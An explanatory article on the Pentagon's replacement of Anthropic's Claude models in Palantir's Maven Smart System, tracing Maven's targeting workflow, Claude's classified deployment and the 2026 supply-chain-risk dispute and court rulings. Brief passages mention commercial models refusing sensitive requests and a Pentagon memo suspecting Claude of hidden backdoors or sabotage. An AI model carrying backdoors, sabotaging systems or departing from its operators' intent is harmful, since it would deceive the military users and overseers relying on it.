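# Palantir's Shyam Sankar on the Pentagon's Replacement of Anthropic's AI Models

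## The interview of 11 October 2026

On Sunday 11 October 2026, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the American software company Palantir, said on CBS's "Face the Nation" that the US military had stopped using artificial intelligence (AI) models from the American developer Anthropic. "It's already been replaced," he answered when the host, Margaret Brennan, asked about Anthropic's models at the Pentagon. He added that the change had not affected operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes the first statement and paraphrases the second.

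The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fell out with Anthropic early in the year over what the military might do with its models. Anthropic wanted a promise that nobody would use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The administration declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and barred it from government contracts, and Anthropic sued. The dispute affected Palantir because its own software used Anthropic's models. "Our products are integrated with Anthropic," its chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC on 12 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). He expected that Palantir would probably add other companies' models. Six months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised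 to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was close to moving its classified work elsewhere. So when Sankar said "already", he meant that the Pentagon had carried out a plan with an October deadline more or less on time.

### Anthropic and its models

Anthropic is a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models. A large language model is an AI system that learns from an enormous body of text how to continue whatever text a user gives it, which enables it to read and summarise documents, answer questions and write computer code. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or "weights". Anyone who has these and enough computing power can run the model.

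Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI do not release the weights of their best models. A customer sends requests to a copy on the developer's servers, or on those of a cloud company, and accepts the developer's terms of use. With an open-weight model, the customer can download the weights and run the model on its own computers. Sankar's example was Nemotron, made by the chip company Nvidia. A licence may still restrict what the customer does with such a model, but the maker cannot turn off a copy on someone else's machines. That is an obvious attraction for a military that had just quarrelled with a supplier over permitted uses.

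A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models at a given time, regardless of who has access to it. Developers release new ones every few weeks, so a model can stop qualifying within months. Vincent's September article also covered early Pentagon deployments of frontier models adapted for military use.

A language model on its own is of limited use to a military headquarters because it only takes in text and returns text. Another program has to fetch the intelligence reports, decide which parts to send to the model, deliver the answer to the right officer and keep a record of what happened. Palantir sells such programs. The most relevant here is the Maven Smart System, or Maven, which US forces use to combine intelligence data and plan operations. Claude was one component of Maven, and Sankar's word "replaced" referred to that component, while Maven itself stayed in place.

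### Sankar and Palantir

Palantir is a data-analytics company based in Miami. In March, Mathews (2026) called it in *Fortune* a key software provider to the Pentagon and the main channel through which the Pentagon had been using Claude. Its two older platforms are Foundry, sold mostly to businesses, and Gotham, built for intelligence and defence customers. A newer product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects AI models to a customer's own data. Yildirim (2026) noted in *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* that Palantir took in nearly $2 billion from the US government in 2025, much of it from the Pentagon.

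Sankar joined Palantir in 2006, when the company was small, with an engineering degree from Cornell and a master's in management science from Stanford. He is chief technology officer and an executive vice president. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile from an advocacy group, credits him with leading the work to build AI into Gotham and Foundry and with developing the Artificial Intelligence Platform. If that is right, he had a large part in designing the software that Claude was added to. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made language models famous, Sankar (2023) was already discussing their use by the armed services and the intelligence agencies in *Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*.

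Sankar's book *Mobilize* argues that the United States must rebuild its industrial base to prevent another great-power war. Hudson Institute's *Shyam Sankar* lists him as a former trustee of the think tank, which works largely on defence and foreign policy. He is also a lieutenant colonel in the US Army Reserve, where he belongs to Detachment 201, a unit for senior technology executives who advise the Army part-time. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale introduced him in *Ep 153* of the podcast *American Optimist* as a patriot and one of his favourite American innovators.

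### What he said

Six subjects from the interview drew attention afterwards.

- The Pentagon has already replaced Anthropic's models, and now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight models such as Nemotron.
- The replacement had no effect on military operations.
- AI does not pick targets, but it lets one person plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, work that would once have taken 50 people two weeks.
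- Brennan asked him about the US strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran.
- Most of America's roughly 2,000 AI researchers share the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and which Sankar called a "millenarian doomsday cult".
- Many AI researchers have taken up smoking to show one another how firmly they believe that AI will cure cancer.

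In February, on the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. On 18 September, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Torpey (2026) summarised the investigation in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reporting that those officials counted too much reliance on Palantir's technology among the causes. Brennan put the Minab question to Sankar, a Palantir executive, three weeks after Bloomberg's investigation appeared.

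Much of the rest of the conversation was about whether the public should welcome AI. Sankar said technology companies had to show Americans "real benefits", meaning jobs and prosperity rather than help with booking a trip, and accept responsibility for designing safe products. He thought fear of AI was an obstacle, and he blamed effective altruism for much of it. He also said that the people who build applications on Palantir's software choose which models to use, and that the freedom to switch between models was driving the company's commercial growth. Whether or not he intended it, that remark makes the Pentagon's change of supplier an advertisement for Palantir.

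### The record of the interview

Sankar was one of five guests that morning and the only one from outside politics. CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Oct. 11, 2026* (2026) lists the others as Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, Senators Chris Murphy and John Barrasso, and Congressman Chris Pappas, who was running for the Senate in New Hampshire. The programme opened with the midterm elections, which were 23 days away, and Sankar appeared in the second half.

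CBS aired only "a portion" of Sankar's interview with Brennan, according to a note at the top of CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), the separate text of the interview. CBS posted that text at 10:31 a.m. Eastern time, more than three hours before the transcript of the full programme, and also released a video of the uncut interview. The interview transcript and the uncut video are the better sources for checking quotations, because a genuine quotation may be missing from the broadcast.

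Nearly everything the press wrote about Sankar in the following week came from this one conversation. Stan's article, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Palantir’s CTO claims AI researchers are smoking* (2026) and TechSpot's *Some AI researchers are taking up smoking* (2026) all came out on 13 October. A French account followed on 14 October and a blog post on 16 October. The number of articles does not strengthen the evidence for what he said about the Pentagon, because they all rely on the same source.

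CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Shyam Sankar*, which collects his public appearances, lists only the CBS conversation for October, once as broadcast and once in full. The list may have gaps, but Stan and Quiroz-Gutierrez do not quote from a second interview either. The CBS interview could more easily be confused with one he gave to Fox News in September, in which he described the push to slow AI development as a "cult-like belief". Bolt (2026), in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*, reported similar remarks on 16 September. He had thus attacked people who fear AI more than three weeks before the CBS interview.

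The published quotations differ in small ways, some of which matter. In *Fortune*, Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Sankar as saying that "so many researchers" have started smoking. *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking* (Gruber, 2026) reproduces a longer extract of the transcript, which has "so many AI researchers" and includes Brennan's interruption: "What? That makes no sense." The claim about planning strikes changed more in the retelling. Stan writes that 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks to plan, which describes something that happened. In the quotation on the CEOInterviews.AI profile, Sankar said that it "would have taken" them two weeks, which can be no more than an estimate.

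### The capacity in which he spoke

Brennan introduced Sankar only by his company title. As *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) notes in its summary, he was speaking as a contractor to the US military, and his company's Maven platform had included Claude. He does not run the Pentagon's purchasing and could not announce its decisions. His Reserve commission does not make him its spokesman either, though it does mean that he serves in the organisation his employer sells to. On Fox News in September, he had addressed conflicts of interest by saying that lawyers manage Palantir's government work carefully to avoid them.

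Sankar was better placed than most officials to know about Claude's removal from Maven, because Palantir's engineers would have had to take part in it or at least would have known about it. But as a supplier, Palantir also stood to gain if customers believed that the switch had been painless, which is a reason to seek other evidence, particularly for his claim about operations.

Sankar had less direct knowledge of the rest of the Pentagon, because Palantir was the main channel for Claude but not the only possible one. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon had made direct agreements in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which would help it develop AI workflows for national security missions. The three companies Sankar named as replacements were therefore already Pentagon suppliers more than a year before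 his television interview. Any work Anthropic did for the Pentagon under its own agreement could have continued or stopped without involving Palantir's software.

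## Project Maven and how Claude entered it

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the software grew, was seven years old when Palantir connected Claude to it. It had begun with a much narrower job than planning strikes. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which created a team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. The team's first task was to automate part of the work of watching drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. Working in 90-day sprints, it had to label footage, buy or write algorithms, find computers to run them and fit the results into existing military systems. It started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

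During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the military's airborne cameras recorded more footage than its analysts could watch, and some of it went unseen. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen describe this backlog in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computer vision offered a way to reduce it. To train a program, people draw boxes around objects such as trucks or boats in many thousands of images and label each one. The program adjusts its parameters until its own boxes and labels match theirs, and can then mark the same kinds of object in new footage.

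Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the team, wanted the program to recognise 38 classes of object initially. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three, according to the Department of Defense's July 2017 news story *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Nine years later, Sankar told CBS that AI was still not selecting targets.

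Google worked on the programme in its first year, under a contract worth about $9 million. Its employees protested when they learned of the contract, and in June 2018 the company decided not to renew it. Palantir took up the work soon afterwards. Google's departure over the military use of its technology came eight years before the quarrel with Anthropic. Unlike Google, Anthropic wanted to stay, but on its own conditions.

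### How Palantir came to the centre

At first Palantir was one contractor among many. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 companies that worked on the Maven Smart System, and some of the soldiers, officials and contractors she interviewed put the number as high as 70. The defence contractor ECS Federal brought in these companies, and sometimes let them go, so suppliers of detection algorithms could be replaced. The programme occasionally gave several companies the same task to see whose approach worked best. Palantir became the main supplier of the user interface and the workflow software behind it, and rose to joint lead contractor with ECS, which made it much harder to remove than a company that supplied a component.

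The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, did the most to shape the software. From 2020 it ran a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Developers improved the system in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, and Palantir's engineers worked beside the soldiers, teaching them to use it and noting what frustrated them. The aim shifted from helping intelligence analysts to helping artillery units choose and hit targets. This caused friction with the intelligence community, which had other plans for the money.

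Soldiers doubted at first that AI would help them. Probasco found that operators later switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling, and that in one case soldiers worked with the developers to improve an algorithm after a change in the weather made detection worse. Attentive users can evidently catch a failing algorithm, but these users had the developers close at hand, and their behavior in exercises is weak evidence of how a busy headquarters behaves in a war.

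General Michael Kurilla, who had commanded the corps, took over US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, in 2022. He brought elements of Maven with him, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Central Command moved the software from exercises to combat, and in February 2024 it used Maven to narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic nine months later, so Maven was helping to find targets in combat before it had Claude.

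### The contracts

From 2022, two Pentagon bodies shared responsibility for the programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, produced the computer-vision models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for Palantir's licences and managed the text-processing functions. Most of the early funding was experimental, with no guarantee of more, and large purchases began only in 2024.

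In May of that year the Army signed a contract with Palantir for up to $480 million over five years. Palantir was the only bidder, according to AFCEA's *Army Contracts Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*. The first order was for $153 million and covered the Joint Staff and some of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region or field, according to Chowdhry's *Palantir Wins $480 Million Army Contract For Maven AI Technology* (2024). In September the Army added a contract for user licences, which Defense Daily lists at $99.8 million, to extend Maven to all the military services. The work it would support included targeting, supply and the management of forces, according to GovCon Wire.

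NATO followed on 25 March 2025, when its Communications and Information Agency completed the purchase of a version for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO did not publish a price. Two months later, the Pentagon added $795 million to the original $480 million contract, raising the total to nearly $1.3 billion and keeping the end date of May 2029 (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*). Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected a large rise in demand over the next four years, particularly from the combatant commands. By March 2026, all of those commands were using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

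Most of these values are ceilings on what the Pentagon may order, and it pays only for what it orders. Palantir also has military business outside Maven. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) describes a separate 2025 agreement, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, for data and software across the Army.

The number of people who used Maven is harder to establish. Sankar told the House Armed Services Committee in 2024 that it had "tens of thousands" of users and urged Congress to provide more money, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. In May 2025 the reported figure was a little over 20,000. Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. If both are right, Maven had about 10,000 users in late 2024 and about 5,000 in the middle of that year, well short of what Sankar told Congress. He may have been counting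 accounts. Central Command alone had about 13,000 accounts in 2024, but only about 2,500 people there logged in at least a few times a week.

### How the Maven Smart System works

Public knowledge of Maven comes mostly from Palantir's documents and the Pentagon's demonstrations, and Probasco deliberately left out operational details. The available accounts agree on the main points.

Maven first brings data together. A headquarters receives drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces, often in formats that do not match. Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Cukor said in March 2026 that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites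 journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme.

Computer vision algorithms then scan the imagery. If a drone passes over a missile launcher, for example, an algorithm puts a labelled yellow box around the launcher on the user's screen, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The programme has separate algorithms for ordinary video and for synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud.

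The next step is to link the detection to whatever else the military knows about that launcher. Maven does this with a single data model, or "ontology", in which each real thing (a launcher, an aircraft, a building, a unit) has a record linked to the relevant images, reports and places. The same record can then include a satellite photograph from Monday and an intercepted message from Tuesday, even though they came from different agencies in different formats. But if the record for a building is wrong or out of date, everyone who opens it sees the same error, and it looks as official as everything else on the map.

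A user who finds the launcher on the map can nominate it as a target. Staff then follow the Army's ordinary procedure. They confirm the object's identity and location, check that it is a lawful target, rank it against others and assign it to a unit that can hit it. Maven helps with the assignment by proposing aircraft or artillery and comparing them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The request goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, analysts examine new imagery and store their damage assessment in Maven. Each user sees only what their role and clearance allow, so allied officers can work in the system alongside Americans.

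Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said in March 2026 that this work had previously taken eight or nine separate systems. In 2024 the Kentucky National Guard, quoted by GovCon Wire, described Maven more modestly, as "not replacing the intelligence analyst's job" but speeding it up. Palantir likewise says that people select and approve the targets. How much time the software saves is a separate question from how carefully people check its output at that speed. None of these steps needs a language model, since the 18th Airborne Corps had carried out the whole sequence, from detection to live fire, without Claude.

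### What the language model does

The detection algorithms mark up images, while the language model gives users another way to work with data the rest of the system has collected. Palantir connects the model to this data through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. If an officer asks which launchers have moved since yesterday, the platform can retrieve the relevant records, send them to the model with the question, and display the answer.

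Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes several tools of this kind. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information and software, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. Another feature helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process, by letting them query a library of disclosure rules in ordinary English. Most of this is office work, such as summarising reports, answering questions, drafting, and filtering large amounts of material.

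Some of this work is closer to combat. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models. In Palantir's 2023 demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about enemy forces and received proposals for dealing with them, although the scenario was invented and the features were still only planned.

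In this design, detection algorithms, rather than the language model, find the launcher in the drone video. Maven keeps the records, and the model's only information about that day's events is what the platform sends it. A commander approves any strike. These limits make it possible to replace the language model with another without changing the map, the detection algorithms or the approval process.

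The division is not strict. Recent versions of Claude can read images as well as text, and *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery in a pilot programme separate from Palantir. A model that ranks detections or drafts courses of action also influences which targets an officer considers first, even if the officer makes every decision. Mande and Allen also raise the possibility that programmers used Claude to write parts of Maven's code, but neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed it.

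### How Claude came in

On 7 November 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 within Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. The models ran on Amazon's cloud in a Palantir environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) explained that this is the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems holding data classified up to secret, one level below top secret. The companies promised faster analysis of large amounts of data, easier document review and help with urgent decisions, which officials would still make. They did not mention Maven, but the Pentagon began adding Claude to it before the end of the year.

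In the announcement, Sankar said he was proud that Palantir was "the first industry partner to bring Claude models to classified environments". He cited an American insurer that had used Claude and Palantir's software to cut a two-week process to three hours, and promised the government the same "asymmetric AI advantage". He made a very similar comparison on CBS in 2026, saying that strike planning had gone from two weeks to four hours. His 2024 promise and his later claim that the switch was painless can both be true if the replacements were as good as Claude.

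In April 2025 the two companies also agreed that Palantir would host Anthropic's Claude application for government customers, as a separate service from Maven. On 6 June, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced versions of Claude built only for classified work, which agencies were already using. These models were better than ordinary Claude at understanding intelligence and defence documents, languages important to national security, and cybersecurity data. They also refused less often when a user gave them classified material. Developers train commercial models to decline some sensitive requests, but analysts need a model that will summarise secret reports. Anthropic's usage policy still limited what the government could do with the answers, and the dispute of 2026 was about those contractual limits.

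The Pentagon's direct agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI followed on 14 July 2025. CDAO (2025) put the ceiling at $200 million for each company and called the planned workflows "agentic", meaning that a model carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one question at a time. Anthropic's award notice, reproduced by HigherGov, shows that the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 on signing, or 1 percent of the ceiling. For that money, Anthropic was to build prototypes tuned on Pentagon data and advise on how adversaries might misuse AI.

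The Pentagon and Anthropic later argued over permitted uses when they renegotiated this agreement, but the best-known military uses of Claude were through Palantir.

### Why Claude was the only one

The four companies' July 2025 contracts had the same ceiling. But in early 2026, Claude was still the only one of their models on the Pentagon's classified networks, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were used only in unclassified settings, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

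Palantir's commercial customers could choose from a catalogue of models, but Claude was the only frontier model available on the classified networks, largely for practical reasons. Those networks are closed to the internet, so someone has to install a copy of the model inside them, on accredited machines, and connect it to the software that people there already use. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in 2026 that this work was so demanding that he could not "just turn on a few other models". Anthropic had a head start because its partners had already done part of the work. Palantir had approval for classified operations, and both Palantir and Amazon were among the few companies with Impact Level 6 accreditation.

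Claude's quality may also have played a part. A senior administration official told Axios that it would be hard to replace Claude quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. The official was threatening to cut Anthropic off at the time and had reason to make it sound dispensable, so the admission deserves some weight. Still, the other companies might have caught up sooner if the Pentagon had pressed them to. In September 2026 Michael told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the lead in AI changes every month and the military could have been tied to a company that had fallen behind.

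## The ban on Anthropic and the court cases

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to expand its use of Claude. It was discussing with Anthropic how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff commercial AI models for unclassified work. As a condition, Anthropic would have to drop its own limits and accept a term letting the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses" (or "all lawful purposes"). Judge Rita Lin of San Francisco set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing mostly on undisputed facts.

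Anthropic's policy for military users was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system picks a target, decides that it meets the criteria for an attack and fires, with no person involved. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two.

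Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael began exchanging emails and draft contract language in December. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, which left Michael little room for compromise. Six days later Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not "second-guessing" the military's expertise. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

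The US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made the dispute worse. Afterwards, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to show what had worried the executive, or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that his company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

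### From the ultimatum to the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national security requires. It is hard to see how both threats could have been sincere, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

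On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that he could not "in good conscience" agree, because in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values or be used for things it could not yet do safely.

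At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months until "a better and more patriotic service" took over. Hegseth also attacked the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, as Sankar would in October.

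Michael's four-page memorandum explaining the risk is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into contracts with defence companies.

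### The arguments over the two exceptions

The Pentagon's best argument was about control. Commanders who plan around a tool need to know it will be available, and a supplier that decides case by case which uses are acceptable gains some control over their decisions. As an example, Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If they did propose this, it was a poor idea, because a headquarters under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone.

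It is also unclear exactly what the limits cover. A drone that a person sends into an area but that chooses its own target there might or might not count as autonomous, and "mass" surveillance has no obvious threshold. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which heard one of the two cases, gave weight to this problem. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority wrote that a dispute over whether the prohibitions covered an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform.

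Anthropic replied that it could not interfere, because the limits existed only in the contract. Once a copy of Claude was running on a classified network, Anthropic could not see what users asked it, change it or turn it off, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. Pentagon staff would therefore have decided for themselves how the limits applied in unclear cases, and Anthropic might never have learned what they decided. Lin also found no evidence that the company had sought any role in approving operations beyond the two limits. Claude would therefore not have stopped in the middle of a battle because someone at Anthropic disapproved. Some uncertainty remains, because a military lawyer has to take a contractual prohibition seriously whether or not the other party can enforce it.

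Anthropic's argument about weapons was technical. A language model can misjudge a situation or depart from what its developers intended, and the risk grows when it acts with little supervision. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. Michael's memorandum weakens one possible reply, that the Pentagon tests each model before using it and can judge reliability for itself. The memorandum called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, without explaining why those tests would miss them. If the Pentagon does not trust its tests to find sabotage, it has little reason to trust them to show that a model is ready to kill without supervision.

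The surveillance exception is harder to defend. Anthropic argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways that lawmakers did not foresee. Officials can already read one person's public posts or look up their movements, but a model could do this for millions of people and combine the results, possibly without breaking any law. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The obvious reply is that Congress should change the law, and that a company should not set surveillance policy through its terms of service. Michael objected to terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", and on this point he had the stronger democratic case.

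Anthropic answered that a seller may decline a lawful job and the buyer may go elsewhere. Neither side seriously disputed that. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Hegseth had said he had others. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could not only stop buying from an American company but also declare it a threat to national security.

### Two statutes and two courts

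Hegseth's determination relied on two laws that define "supply chain risk" differently. Congress assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March 2026, one there and one in the federal district court in San Francisco.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("section 3252") | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (the "2018 Act") |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protects the Pentagon's national security systems; dates from 2010 | Protects federal agencies' information technology; part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
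| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, with a chance to respond first, unless urgent national security requires delay |
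| Court | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Both laws require the secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, which went much further than either law.

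### The San Francisco rulings

Lin ruled first, temporarily blocking the measures before her on 26 March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. She delayed the order's effect by seven days so that the government could appeal, as DW reported, and noted that the government remained free not to use Anthropic's products. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer said at the time that the ban stood despite her order, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. He was partly right, because Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 Act.

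In her final 59-page ruling on 27 August, Anthropic won on almost everything. The government had first justified the designation by alleging that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery and disable it, but by the summer it had dropped most of that argument. The evidence showed that a deployed model does not change, that Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it, and that cloud providers and the Pentagon test the replacement before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic, based on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

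Lin thought this came close to admitting retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Given how officials had acted, she did not believe that they had really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat. Michael kept negotiating after calling the company hostile. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, with the two limits already in place. In April the administration was discussing how agencies might use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and press reports said that the National Security Agency was already deploying it. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", and wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

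She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the decision was arbitrary. Nothing in the record showed what less intrusive measures he had considered. She found that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled the company to notice and a hearing before the penalty, because the government had shown no urgency. She also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to boycott the company. Lin rejected a claim about the separation of powers, along with claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

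The evidence about the motive for the ban is strong but mixed. In his announcement, Hegseth sneered at Anthropic's beliefs and also complained that the company would not give the military unrestricted access for lawful purposes. The insults can be read as the reason for the ban or as abuse added to a commercial grievance. Lin and the judges in Washington disagreed on this point.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

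The Washington case went badly for Anthropic from the beginning. The company asked for an emergency suspension of the 2018 Act designation and presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused in the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US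 Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned at the hearing on 19 May whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

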